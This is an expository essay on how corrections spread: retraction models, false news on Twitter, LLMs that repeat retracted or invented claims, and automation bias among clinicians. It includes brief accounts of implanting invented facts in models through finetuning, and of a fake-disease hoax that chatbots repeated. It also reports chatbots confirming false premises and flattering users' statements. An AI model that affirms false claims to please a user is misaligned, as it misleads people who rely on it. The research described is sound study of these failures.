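LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, in *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (2021), simulate a group in which some people never hear the correction to a false claim. Each person either hasn't heard the claim, believes it, or knows it was retracted. In every round, two connected people talk. A believer always passes the claim on if the other person hasn't heard it. Someone who knows about the retraction passes it only to a believer, who accepts it at once.

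The last rule assumes that people have little reason to mention that a study of an AI tool was fraudulent to someone who has never heard of the study. The retraction lags behind the claim because it can spread only among people who have already heard the claim.

Suppose a group of 1,000 people, all connected to one another, contains one believer and one person who knows about the retraction. Then 998 possible conversations would spread the claim, and only one would spread the retraction. In a group of ten, the numbers are eight and one, so small groups have a better chance of catching a false claim early. In the simulations, an average of about 40% of people in groups of ten held the false belief at some point, compared with 90% in groups of 1,000.

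If people never stop sharing what they know, every believer eventually hears the retraction, as long as a chain of acquaintances connects everyone. LaCroix and colleagues then let people lose interest after a fixed number of rounds. The table shows typical results for 100 people who could all meet. Two of them talk in each round, so each person averages two conversations in 100 rounds.

| Rounds before people stop sharing | Conversations per person in that time | Typical result |
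|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | Neither the claim nor the retraction spreads |
| 75 to 100 | 1.5 to 2 | The claim spreads but the retraction doesn't |
| 200 to 300 | 4 to 6 | Both spread, and some people remain believers |
| 400 | 8 | The retraction replaces the claim |

In the middle two rows, some people believe the claim permanently, although they would drop it as soon as anyone corrected them. They never meet anyone who is still talking about the retraction. The figures are averages, and individual runs varied a good deal.

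In the model, when people share news for 200 rounds, a later retraction can, surprisingly, leave fewer believers at the end than a prompt one. The prompt retraction may die out before it becomes relevant to enough people. Suppose one person in a group of 100 knows about the retraction. If five people believe the claim, 5 of the 4,950 possible conversations would pass the retraction on. If 90 believe it, 90 of those conversations would, so the retraction is 18 times as likely to spread in the next round.

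This is a poor reason to delay correcting a claim about an AI system. The model counts only people's final beliefs, but delay generally increases the number who believe the claim at some point, and they may buy the system or rely on it in the meantime. On more realistic networks, an immediate retraction by the person who made the claim can stop it before it spreads at all.

Retractions also worked better in the simulations when they came from the claim's original source, because they could follow the same paths through the network. Retractions from someone else took longer to reach the believers. When the group was divided into two camps, with the claim starting in one and the retraction in the other, more people in the first camp went on believing the claim, but only if the camps were very separate. In one such simulation, each person had about 20 connections within her own camp of 50, while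 only about ten connections joined the two camps. AI enthusiasts and sceptics read and talk to each other more than that, though perhaps not much about each other's mistakes.

Memon and colleagues were testing this model when they found that highly cited papers lose more citations after a retraction. O'Connor worked on both papers. The researchers could not delay retractions experimentally, so they tested whether widely known papers are easier to retract, which the model implies for the same reason it implies that delay helps. After they controlled for a paper's earlier citations and other differences, the time taken to retract it had no significant effect on how much attention the retraction received. This fits a model in which delay helps only by making a claim better known.

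They also mention another explanation for the difference in citations. Researchers are fairly good at predicting which findings will hold up, so they may avoid citing weak papers from the start. A little-cited paper may then lose few citations after its retraction because few people had trusted it.

### What people share online

Researchers have much better data on how news spreads than on how corrections spread. In this research, a cascade is a chain of shares that starts from one post, whether or not the people sharing it ignored evidence of their own.

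*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) studied about 126,000 retweet cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, using stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

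Vosoughi and colleagues found that the odds of someone sharing a false story were 70% higher than for a true one, after allowing for characteristics of the original poster such as follower count. The accounts that spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so popularity cannot explain the difference. Automated accounts spread true and false stories at about the same rate. False stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, which may have made people more likely to share them, but the study could not show that novelty was the cause.

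Fact-checkers may choose unusual stories, so the researchers had three students judge a second set that no fact-checker had examined. The results were nearly identical. Because both sets consisted of rumours, the results don't show that falsehood spreads faster than uncontested news. The data end in 2017 and may not describe the platform today.

Vosoughi and colleagues had also reported that false stories spread more deeply, through longer chains of people, but larger cascades are usually deeper. Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the Twitter data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* and found that the differences in structure disappeared when they compared true and false cascades of the same size. Stanford News (2021) reports that if a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart by their pattern of spread.

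A small difference in how readily people share a story can produce both effects. Suppose each person who shares a true story leads an average of 0.8 others to share it. The average cascade then contains

$$1+0.8+0.8^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-0.8}=5$$

people. If the figure for a false story is 0.9, the average is 10. The false story also has more than three times as many people at the tenth step of the chain ($0.9^{10}\approx0.35$ against $0.8^{10}\approx0.11$). It spreads by the same process as the true story, only a little more easily.

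The reanalysis does not change the main finding that false stories reached more people. But it counts against the idea that a platform could identify false stories by their unusually long chains of shares. Juul and Ugander suggest that it may be enough to make people less likely to share false stories. Cascade size is also a safer measure than chain length. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that Twitter attributes every share to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who passed a story to whom, and the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade.

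There is less evidence on corrections. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* examined French political posts around the 2017 election and found an average of 27.3 shares for each false story and 7.12 for each debunking article. This is the kind of lag LaCroix and colleagues assume. But the study took its debunking articles from one newspaper, *Le Monde*, and may have missed many published elsewhere. It also doesn't show whether the corrections reached the people who had seen the false stories, and a few shares among those people would do more good than many among people who had never believed the stories.

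### What the models leave out

In the cascade model, managers see only one another's decisions. Real managers can ask how a trial went, and one honest conversation may reveal evidence that they couldn't infer from the purchase alone. Claims about AI also usually come with some stated evidence. The model fits best when people know that a company has adopted a tool, or that an expert has endorsed a finding, but can't find out why.

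LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have no reasoning biases, no degrees of belief and no reason to hide a retraction. The firefighter and warehouse experiments show that people may keep using a claim after hearing it has no support, so the model probably makes corrections look too effective. Researchers could replace the agents with LLMs that write and read articles, but they would have to show that LLMs handle corrections as people do.

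In other ways, the model may make corrections look too weak. It leaves out journals and search engines, which can reach many people at once and keep displaying a retraction for years. If the model included one such source that everyone consulted, the false belief would eventually disappear. Some retractions also interest people who never heard the original claim. MIT's statement on the materials-discovery paper was itself reported as news, and anyone who read about the scandal before hearing the paper's claims would have been hard to mislead later.

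Believers in the model also never lose interest in the claim, so they are as ready to hear a correction after two years as after two days. Online, interest fades much sooner. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media* reports that the average cascade lasted about 150 hours for false rumours and 72 hours for true ones. Believers who have lost interest may ignore a late correction, so the supposed benefit of delay is doubtful.

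Neither model fits a superseded claim well. A reader who hears about newer tools should still accept METR's 2025 result, but as a finding from 2025, and none of LaCroix and colleagues' three states describes that position.

### Testing the models on a dated claim

The materials-discovery paper would make a useful test of LaCroix and colleagues' model because the dates of the claim (November 2024) and the correction (16 May 2025) are known. A researcher could ask people who remember the paper's results whether they believe them, then whether they had heard about MIT's statement. If the model is right, most of those who still believe the results will not have heard about the statement. If most have, belief perseverance or distrust of MIT would be a better explanation, and publicising the statement more widely would do little good.

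The timing of later endorsements would also help show how the correction spread. If people had mainly been copying one another and the correction reached nearly all of them, endorsements should have dropped sharply after 16 May. If the correction had to pass from person to person, endorsements should have declined slowly and perhaps never stopped. A researcher would need to allow for publication delays, and to group endorsements that drew on the same source so as not to count one error many times.

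A researcher could test whether the source of a correction matters by comparing readers of outlets that reported both the claim and its withdrawal with readers of outlets that reported only the claim. If it does, more of the second group should believe the claim. Different outlets attract different readers, though, so the researcher would also want to know how much each group trusted AI research beforehand.

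Testing whether famous claims are easier to correct would require many withdrawn AI papers, not just one, each matched with similar papers as in Memon and colleagues' study. The study should report both the number and the percentage of citations lost. A famous paper that gets one citation instead of the 100 it would have received has lost 99%, while an obscure paper that gets none instead of one has lost 100%. By percentage alone, withdrawing the obscure paper looks more successful, even though it prevented only one citation and withdrawing the famous paper prevented 99.

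## Language models that repeat discredited claims

In the models just described, people hear about claims from one another, but many now ask a chatbot instead. Suppose someone asks one why AI tools help the best scientists most, which was a finding of the materials-discovery paper that MIT disowned. The chatbot's training data may include news articles from before MIT's statement. If the chatbot searches the web, it may retrieve one of those articles, still without a note about the withdrawal. The question also presupposes that the finding is true, and the chatbot may answer without challenging that assumption.

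### Training text without the correction

An LLM learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If 40 articles in the collection repeat a withdrawn figure and 10 report the withdrawal, a system that reproduced those proportions would leave out the withdrawal 80% of the time. Training collections often contain no correction. Gracia estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, holds about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of those he sampled, nothing in peS2o mentioned the retraction.

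In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested what models learn from such text. He chose 161 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave three models each paper's title and abstract, without web access. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the papers as retracted (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%). All three recognised the same 14 papers, where fewer than one would be expected by chance, so they had evidently learned something about those retractions. But their explanations were usually wrong.

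The models rarely made the opposite mistake. From titles and abstracts, they called a sound paper retracted only 28 times in about 48,800 answers. An answer of "retracted" is therefore worth following up, but an answer of "not retracted" means very little. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a famous paper has been withdrawn, which is odds of 1 to 9. GPT OSS would answer "not retracted" for 82% of retracted papers and for nearly all sound ones, so her odds become

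$$\frac19\times\frac{0.82}{1}\approx0.09,$$

and her estimate falls only to about 8%.

Gracia's tests on European Union law suggest that models also lack a way to tell which of two versions applies. He used acts with official corrections, such as a directive whose French text first required people to keep certain records for at least one year and was corrected to two. He asked five models 59 questions about corrected passages without giving them any documents. They gave neither version in 57% of answers. When they gave one, it was the uncorrected version 45% of the time. When he showed them both passages without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When he added dates and marked one passage as a correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time.

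A model can use a label in the question much more easily than one buried in its training text, and Gracia did not test labels in training. He also did not show that the collections he searched caused the wrong answers. A model trained on a legal collection full of uncorrected passages was no more likely to prefer the errors than the model its developers started from. A single AI model made most of the judgments in his study, and he co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool he used.

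*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes teaching models invented facts through *finetuning*, or further training, on documents written to support them. Models learned a fact better when the documents agreed with one another and stated it directly. Making the sources look more or less credible had little effect. If ordinary training works similarly, one authoritative retraction notice may do little to offset many consistent articles that repeat the claim.

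### A nonsense phrase and an invented disease

Models can also pick up accidental errors. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique, but it doesn't exist. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces the phrase to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase later turned up in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. By April 2025 it had appeared in 22 papers.

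The researchers gave models snippets of the original, badly scanned papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Snoswell and colleagues think the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages. The test shows that the models could reproduce the phrase when completing these snippets, but not how often they recommended the technique to users. Developers could filter out the phrase, but a simple filter would also remove articles that explain the mistake.

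In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints about bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to computer screens. They had invented the condition, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The preprints thanked a colleague at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated, "This entire paper is made up."

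By that April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, but others were to questions about discoloured eyelids, so a false premise in the question cannot explain them all. The speed with which the answers appeared suggests that some chatbots found the pages by searching the web, although Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax to show how training data affects answers.

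*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India made the same mistake, citing the preprints as genuine in a medical journal that later retracted their paper. Like the physicists who copied misprinted references, they had probably not read what they cited.

### Whether chatbots flag retracted papers

A chatbot with web access could check whether a paper has been retracted, so it might do better than Thelwall's offline models. But in 2025, chatbots often failed to warn users. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers, 30 times each. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or relevant errors. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a study by Yao and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek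 and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, compared nine free tools between June and September 2025 using 15 retracted papers, ten of them highly cited and five recently retracted. For each paper, they asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it. The table shows the number of papers out of 15.

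| Tool | All five answers correct | Retracted paper in a topic overview without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The bottom three are tools built for scientific work, so a researcher might reasonably expect them to do best. Under the strict scoring, an answer that called a paper "controversial" without saying that the journal had retracted it counted as wrong, and one wrong answer in five ruled out a perfect score. The last column may make some tools look better than they were, because a tool that failed to find the paper would also have made no unflagged mention of it.

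Asking a chatbot to check a reference list can create new errors. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, including 50 retracted and 50 unretracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of his unretracted ones. They wrongly flagged only about 4.5% of papers by other people named J. Boldt, so the author's reputation may have partly influenced their answers. When the researchers retested seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers had changed to advice such as "worth double-checking".

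These chatbots are all more than a year old, and newer ones may search more carefully. Still, the results show that a chatbot with web access won't necessarily check a paper's status.

### False premises in the question

A model may have the right information and still fail to use it when a question assumes the opposite. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measures models' accuracy on false claims as questions presuppose them more strongly, on a scale from 0 to 4. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, with medium reasoning, fell from 78.8% to 29.6%. Qwen 3 8B fell from 74.7% to 36.5% without reasoning and from 80.0% to 55.2% with it, so reasoning reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

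*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes a similar test of seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. Sometimes the researchers asked directly whether a false statement was true. At other times they posed as a student or professor who mentioned the statement while asking for search terms or papers. In these cases, 65.3% of responses objected to the statement in some way, but many did so only indirectly, for example by calling it an oversimplification. In 29.4%, the response also praised or confirmed the statement.

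Because an objection can't correct users who miss it, the researchers had 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rate false statements before and after reading a response. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably made people more accurate, and even then they rated the statements inaccurate less than half the time. The responses averaged about 47 lines, two or three of which contained the objection. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by an indirect objection had a significant effect. The reason for this difference is unclear, partly because the Chinese participants were also better educated.

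Someone who asks why AI tools help the best scientists most could therefore get a better answer by first asking whether that finding still holds. The researchers also got models to object more often by starting their responses with "Wait a minute", although this made some object to true statements too.

### Articles that become material for other articles

Chatbot answers and machine-written articles end up online, where other models may use them. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) simulated this process with twelve facts, each paired with a false alternative. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington in 2015, and the false version moved it to Houston. Ten facts came from collections used to test fact-checking, and two came from NASA's records.

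Four models wrote the articles: Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model had its own community, in which two writers each produced a short article per round. Each writer received twelve items: six that gave the false account, two that gave the correct account, two that provided shared context, and the two articles from the previous round.

After two rounds, Liu split each community into two versions. In one, writers kept receiving the previous round's articles. In the other, they received outside material instead, with three false accounts for every correct one and the same word limits. Both versions ran for three more rounds, and the whole experiment produced 768 articles. Liu instructed the writers to use the supplied material, not to check it.

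Liu recorded whether each article mentioned, endorsed or rejected the complete false claim. "NASA held the briefing in Houston" endorses the claim, while "the report that NASA held it in Houston is false" mentions and rejects it. "Some posts say Houston and others say Washington" mentions it without endorsing or rejecting it. An article that says only "Washington" doesn't mention the false claim, so it gives the next writer no false venue to repeat. The table shows the results for the 96 articles that each version produced in the final round.

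| What the article did | Outside material instead | Earlier articles returned | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 | 2.08 to 13.54 |
| Mentioned it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.17 | −4.17 to 11.46 |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 | −8.33 | −22.92 to 6.25 |
| Rejected it | 15 | 18 | +3.12 | −3.12 to 10.42 |
| Adopted the correct account | 25 | 22 | −3.12 | −9.38 to 3.12 |

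When models received earlier generated articles, they mentioned false claims more often but seemed to endorse them less. Counting only endorsements would have shown an improvement, even though more articles repeated the false claim. The fall in endorsements could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. The rise in mentions is better supported, but six of the seven additional articles came from Kimi. DeepSeek mentioned the false claim in every article in both versions, so its figure could not rise.

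One article about the briefing stated, "Most community posts place the event in Houston." This accurately described what the writer had received, but the false posts were copies of a single account, so their number was not evidence that the account was true.

### Removing the false detail

Liu then tested whether removing the false detail from earlier articles would stop language models from repeating it in later ones. An edit might change "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location" and leave the rest of the article unchanged. GLM and DeepSeek wrote new articles from the edited and the original versions.

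Removing the detail changed little. For the twelve facts, the false claim appeared without a rejection in 35 of 48 articles based on the originals and 36 of 48 based on the edited versions. When Liu repeated the test, both figures were 36. One writer that received the edited article about the briefing still wrote the sentence about Houston, presumably because other items it received named the city. The edit did make a difference for a misquotation in a separate set of three test cases. GLM repeated the misquotation in both articles based on the original and in neither article based on the edited version.

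This was a weak test of editing, because only 28 of the 60 earlier articles, counting those for the extra cases, were edited. The other 32 met Liu's conditions for leaving them unchanged, and the averages include them. The result still suggests that amending one old article about a withdrawn paper will achieve little while many others repeat the paper's claims.

The source material also limits what the main experiment can show. Three-quarters of the accounts were entirely false, so it is unsurprising that 85 of 96 articles mentioned the false claim even without recirculation. A community with mostly accurate sources might behave differently. GLM, one of the four models that wrote the articles, also classified them. A check of the final round by Qwen, another of the four, showed the same pattern, with mentions rising from 79 to 84 and endorsements falling from 19 to 9. Liu reviewed only samples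 by hand.

### Conversations that reduce false beliefs

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Costello and others in which a chatbot responded to people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 22%, and the reduction lasted. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, so the facts apparently mattered more than the conversation itself. However, the experiments described earlier found that LLMs can also persuade people towards conspiracy theories.

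The chatbot in that experiment had instructions to correct a belief, and it addressed that belief throughout. But someone who mentions a false claim while asking for something else may get only one hedged objection in a long answer. This contrast probably explains much of the difference between these results and those in *Pushback in a Haystack*.

Correcting particular beliefs may not teach people to spot false claims for themselves. Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news headlines and their images were real or fake over a month. In each session, participants discussed some items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% with the chatbot's help. But on the new items, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes.

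The chatbot may not have caused the decline. All of the participants used it, so the study can't rule out that they did worse because they had grown tired of the task. The study also found no evidence that they became better at judging news without the chatbot. It may overstate how much a chatbot helps, because the researchers tested theirs on 55 items beforehand and dropped the six it got wrong. People who use a chatbot to check the news would still encounter such items.

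## Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. For example, someone might accept a chatbot's doubtful answer about a paper even though they could look the paper up on the journal's website. This bias can lead people to make *commission errors*, where they act on the aid's wrong advice, and *omission errors*, where they miss something the aid failed to flag.

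Suppose a hospital's software checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. A doctor who cancels a drug her patient needs because of a false alarm makes a commission error. If the software misses a dangerous combination and she prescribes it without checking the reference book on her desk, she makes an omission error. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

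To show that a doctor who followed wrong advice from software did so out of automation bias, researchers need to establish that she neglected better information within her reach, and that she did so because the aid was automated. The error alone isn't enough evidence. She may have had good reason to expect the software to do better than she would, in which case she was justified in deferring to it even though it turned out badly. Or she may take wrong advice just as readily from a colleague, in which case her problem is with advice in general.

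### Students in a simulated cockpit

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, when computers were taking over more of a pilot's work. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Some students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them when to respond. These students knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but could be wrong.

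When the computer failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without a computer. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Students without a computer received no recommendations, so there is no comparison rate for these errors, and the evidence that the computer caused errors is clearer for missed events than for wrong actions. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have.

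An aid that makes people less watchful can still reduce the total number of events they miss. Suppose a student responds to every event the computer announces and misses 41% of the rest. If the computer announces 95% of events, she misses

$$0.05\times0.41\approx 2\%$$

of them, fewer than the 3% she would miss alone. If it announces only 90%, she misses about 4%. The 41% would probably change as well, since people tend to check a less reliable aid more often.

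### Complacency and attention

*Complacency* means monitoring an automated system less than one should. A pilot who stops watching the autopilot is complacent even if the autopilot never fails. Automation bias concerns what people decide rather than where they look.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave people two tasks to do by hand while a computer handled a third. People often missed the computer's failures, particularly if it had been consistently reliable. They did much better when watching the computer was their only job.

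In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention plays a central part in both. A busy person shifts attention away from the task that the computer usually does well, and then has less information for spotting bad advice. Both problems occurred in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias.

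They also discuss people who looked at the information that contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway, apparently without taking in what they had seen. Requiring a doctor to open the test results before accepting a computer's diagnosis may therefore not be enough to prevent this mistake.

Missing a failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent. Moray and Inagaki pointed out in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that nobody can watch everything at once, and that it makes sense to check the most reliable system least often. Suppose a check takes two minutes and the system is wrong once in 500 cases. Finding one error takes nearly 17 hours on average, which is worthwhile if the error could crash an aircraft but not if it would misfile an email. Researchers therefore need to work out how often someone should have checked before they can call her complacent.

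### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

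| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped only when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced readers gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found much less automation bias among the more senior of 20 trainee radiologists, though the trainees judged written cases rather than images.

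Explaining an AI's advice may not stop people from over-trusting it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. A doctor who has already formed an opinion can compare the advice with it.

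### Forty-four physicians trained to use AI

Warning physicians about AI's mistakes does not necessarily protect them either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

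All the physicians had conventional resources and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 physicians and left them all unmodified for the other 22. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

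Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The raw difference is 11.6 points, but the researchers report an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

An adjusted difference comes from a statistical model, which estimates how far apart the groups would have been if they had been alike in other respects. Random assignment makes groups alike only on average, and with 22 physicians in each, one group can easily be a little stronger or complete a slightly easier mix of cases. The model in effect treats the group with flawed advice as having had a head start of 2.4 points:

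$$(84.9-73.3)+2.4=14.0.$$

Both the raw and adjusted differences understate the effect of the flawed recommendations, because the group that received them did so in only three of the six cases and got sound recommendations in the rest. If both groups did equally well in the cases with sound recommendations, the whole difference comes from the other half. The flawed recommendations then lowered scores by about 23 points per case on the raw figures, or 28 on the adjusted ones. If the 30% who never consulted ChatGPT were unaffected, the adjusted loss among those who did consult it would be about 40 points ($28/0.7$).

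These scores mostly reflect whether the physician got the main diagnosis right. According to MedPath, the most accurate main diagnosis earned 18 points, while any other item, such as a finding that supported a diagnosis, earned at most 1. An earlier plan in the AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the main diagnosis only 2 points. Under that plan, a physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis but reasoned well about the alternatives would have lost much less. On the main diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

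All the participants had received the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. They might have done even worse without it.

### Whether it matters that the advice came from a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have had the same effect. If a respected specialist had given the physicians the same flawed recommendations, the physicians' scores would presumably have fallen too. The effect would then be a general susceptibility to bad advice, and calling it automation bias would wrongly attribute it to the machine.

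The trial can't resolve this objection. According to the AEA RCT Registry, Qazi and colleagues planned to measure automation bias by the difference in scores. By that standard, any computer advice that influences people demonstrates the bias.

The trial also had no group without recommendations, so the difference between its groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit that the other group got from right advice. The mixed advice lowered physicians' scores if they would have scored 80% alone, but raised them if they would have scored 70%, though by less than error-free advice would have. Other studies do find that wrong advice makes people less accurate than they would be alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites one with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline.

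The trial still matters to hospitals despite this objection. Accepting a wrong diagnosis harms the patient whoever suggested it, and a doctor may consult a chatbot far more often than a specialist. But the remedy depends on what physicians are deferring to. If they defer too much to machines in particular, training could concentrate on how AI fails. If they defer too much to any confident advice, they need practice in reaching their own diagnosis first, and hospitals should also worry about deference to senior colleagues.

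To find out, researchers could give physicians identical wrong advice and vary only who they say wrote it.

1. They write one recommendation for each case, some right and some wrong.
2. They randomly tell each physician either that a specialist wrote it or that an AI system did.
3. They give both advisers the same track record, such as being right in 85% of past cases. Otherwise a physician who thinks AI more accurate than specialists could reasonably follow it more often.
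4. They leave some cases without any recommendation, to measure how well physicians do alone.
5. They record which test results and reference works each physician opens.

If physicians accept 60% of the wrong recommendations under either label, Zwaan and colleagues are right. If they accept 60% from the AI system and 45% from the specialist, the label accounts for the 15-point difference. The records from the last step would show whether physicians also checked less when they thought a machine had written the advice, as the definition of automation bias requires. To test for omission errors, some recommendations would need to leave out an important finding instead of getting it wrong.

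Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the one in Pakistan. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% acceptance, researchers would need about 390 independent decisions about wrong advice under each label. In Qazi and colleagues' experiment, 22 physicians each received flawed advice in three cases, for a total of 66 decisions.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts. They told some physicians that the advice came from AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate under either label. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI.

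This supports Zwaan and colleagues, at least for X-rays. It doesn't rule out a smaller difference between the labels, and doctors' opinions of AI have probably changed since 2021. The advice was also a short written finding. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent text from an LLM may convey more confidence than it should, but says the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly. An experiment that compares labels wouldn't test it either if the AI's and the specialist's advice used the same wording, so researchers would have to vary the style separately.

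### A traffic light for doubtful advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors.

The remedy had two parts. First, physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, which was meant to give them a realistic general expectation. Second, they saw a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. This rating was the average of scores from three LLMs from different model families. A red light was meant to direct physicians' attention to the cases that needed it most.

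The group with both cues scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the physicians got both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. The case-by-case rating seems more likely to have helped, since a physician can't use a general accuracy figure to identify which recommendations are wrong.

The 7.6-point gain doesn't measure how often physicians accepted wrong advice, or whether the cues made them reject more of the right advice. In the trial's protocol, Qazi and colleagues' main hypothesis was about the flawed cases. But a warning that improves results in those cases may worsen them in the others, for example if a sound recommendation gets an amber light.

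Suppose the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. If the cues cost $c$ points in cases with right advice, they must have gained

$$g=15.2+c$$

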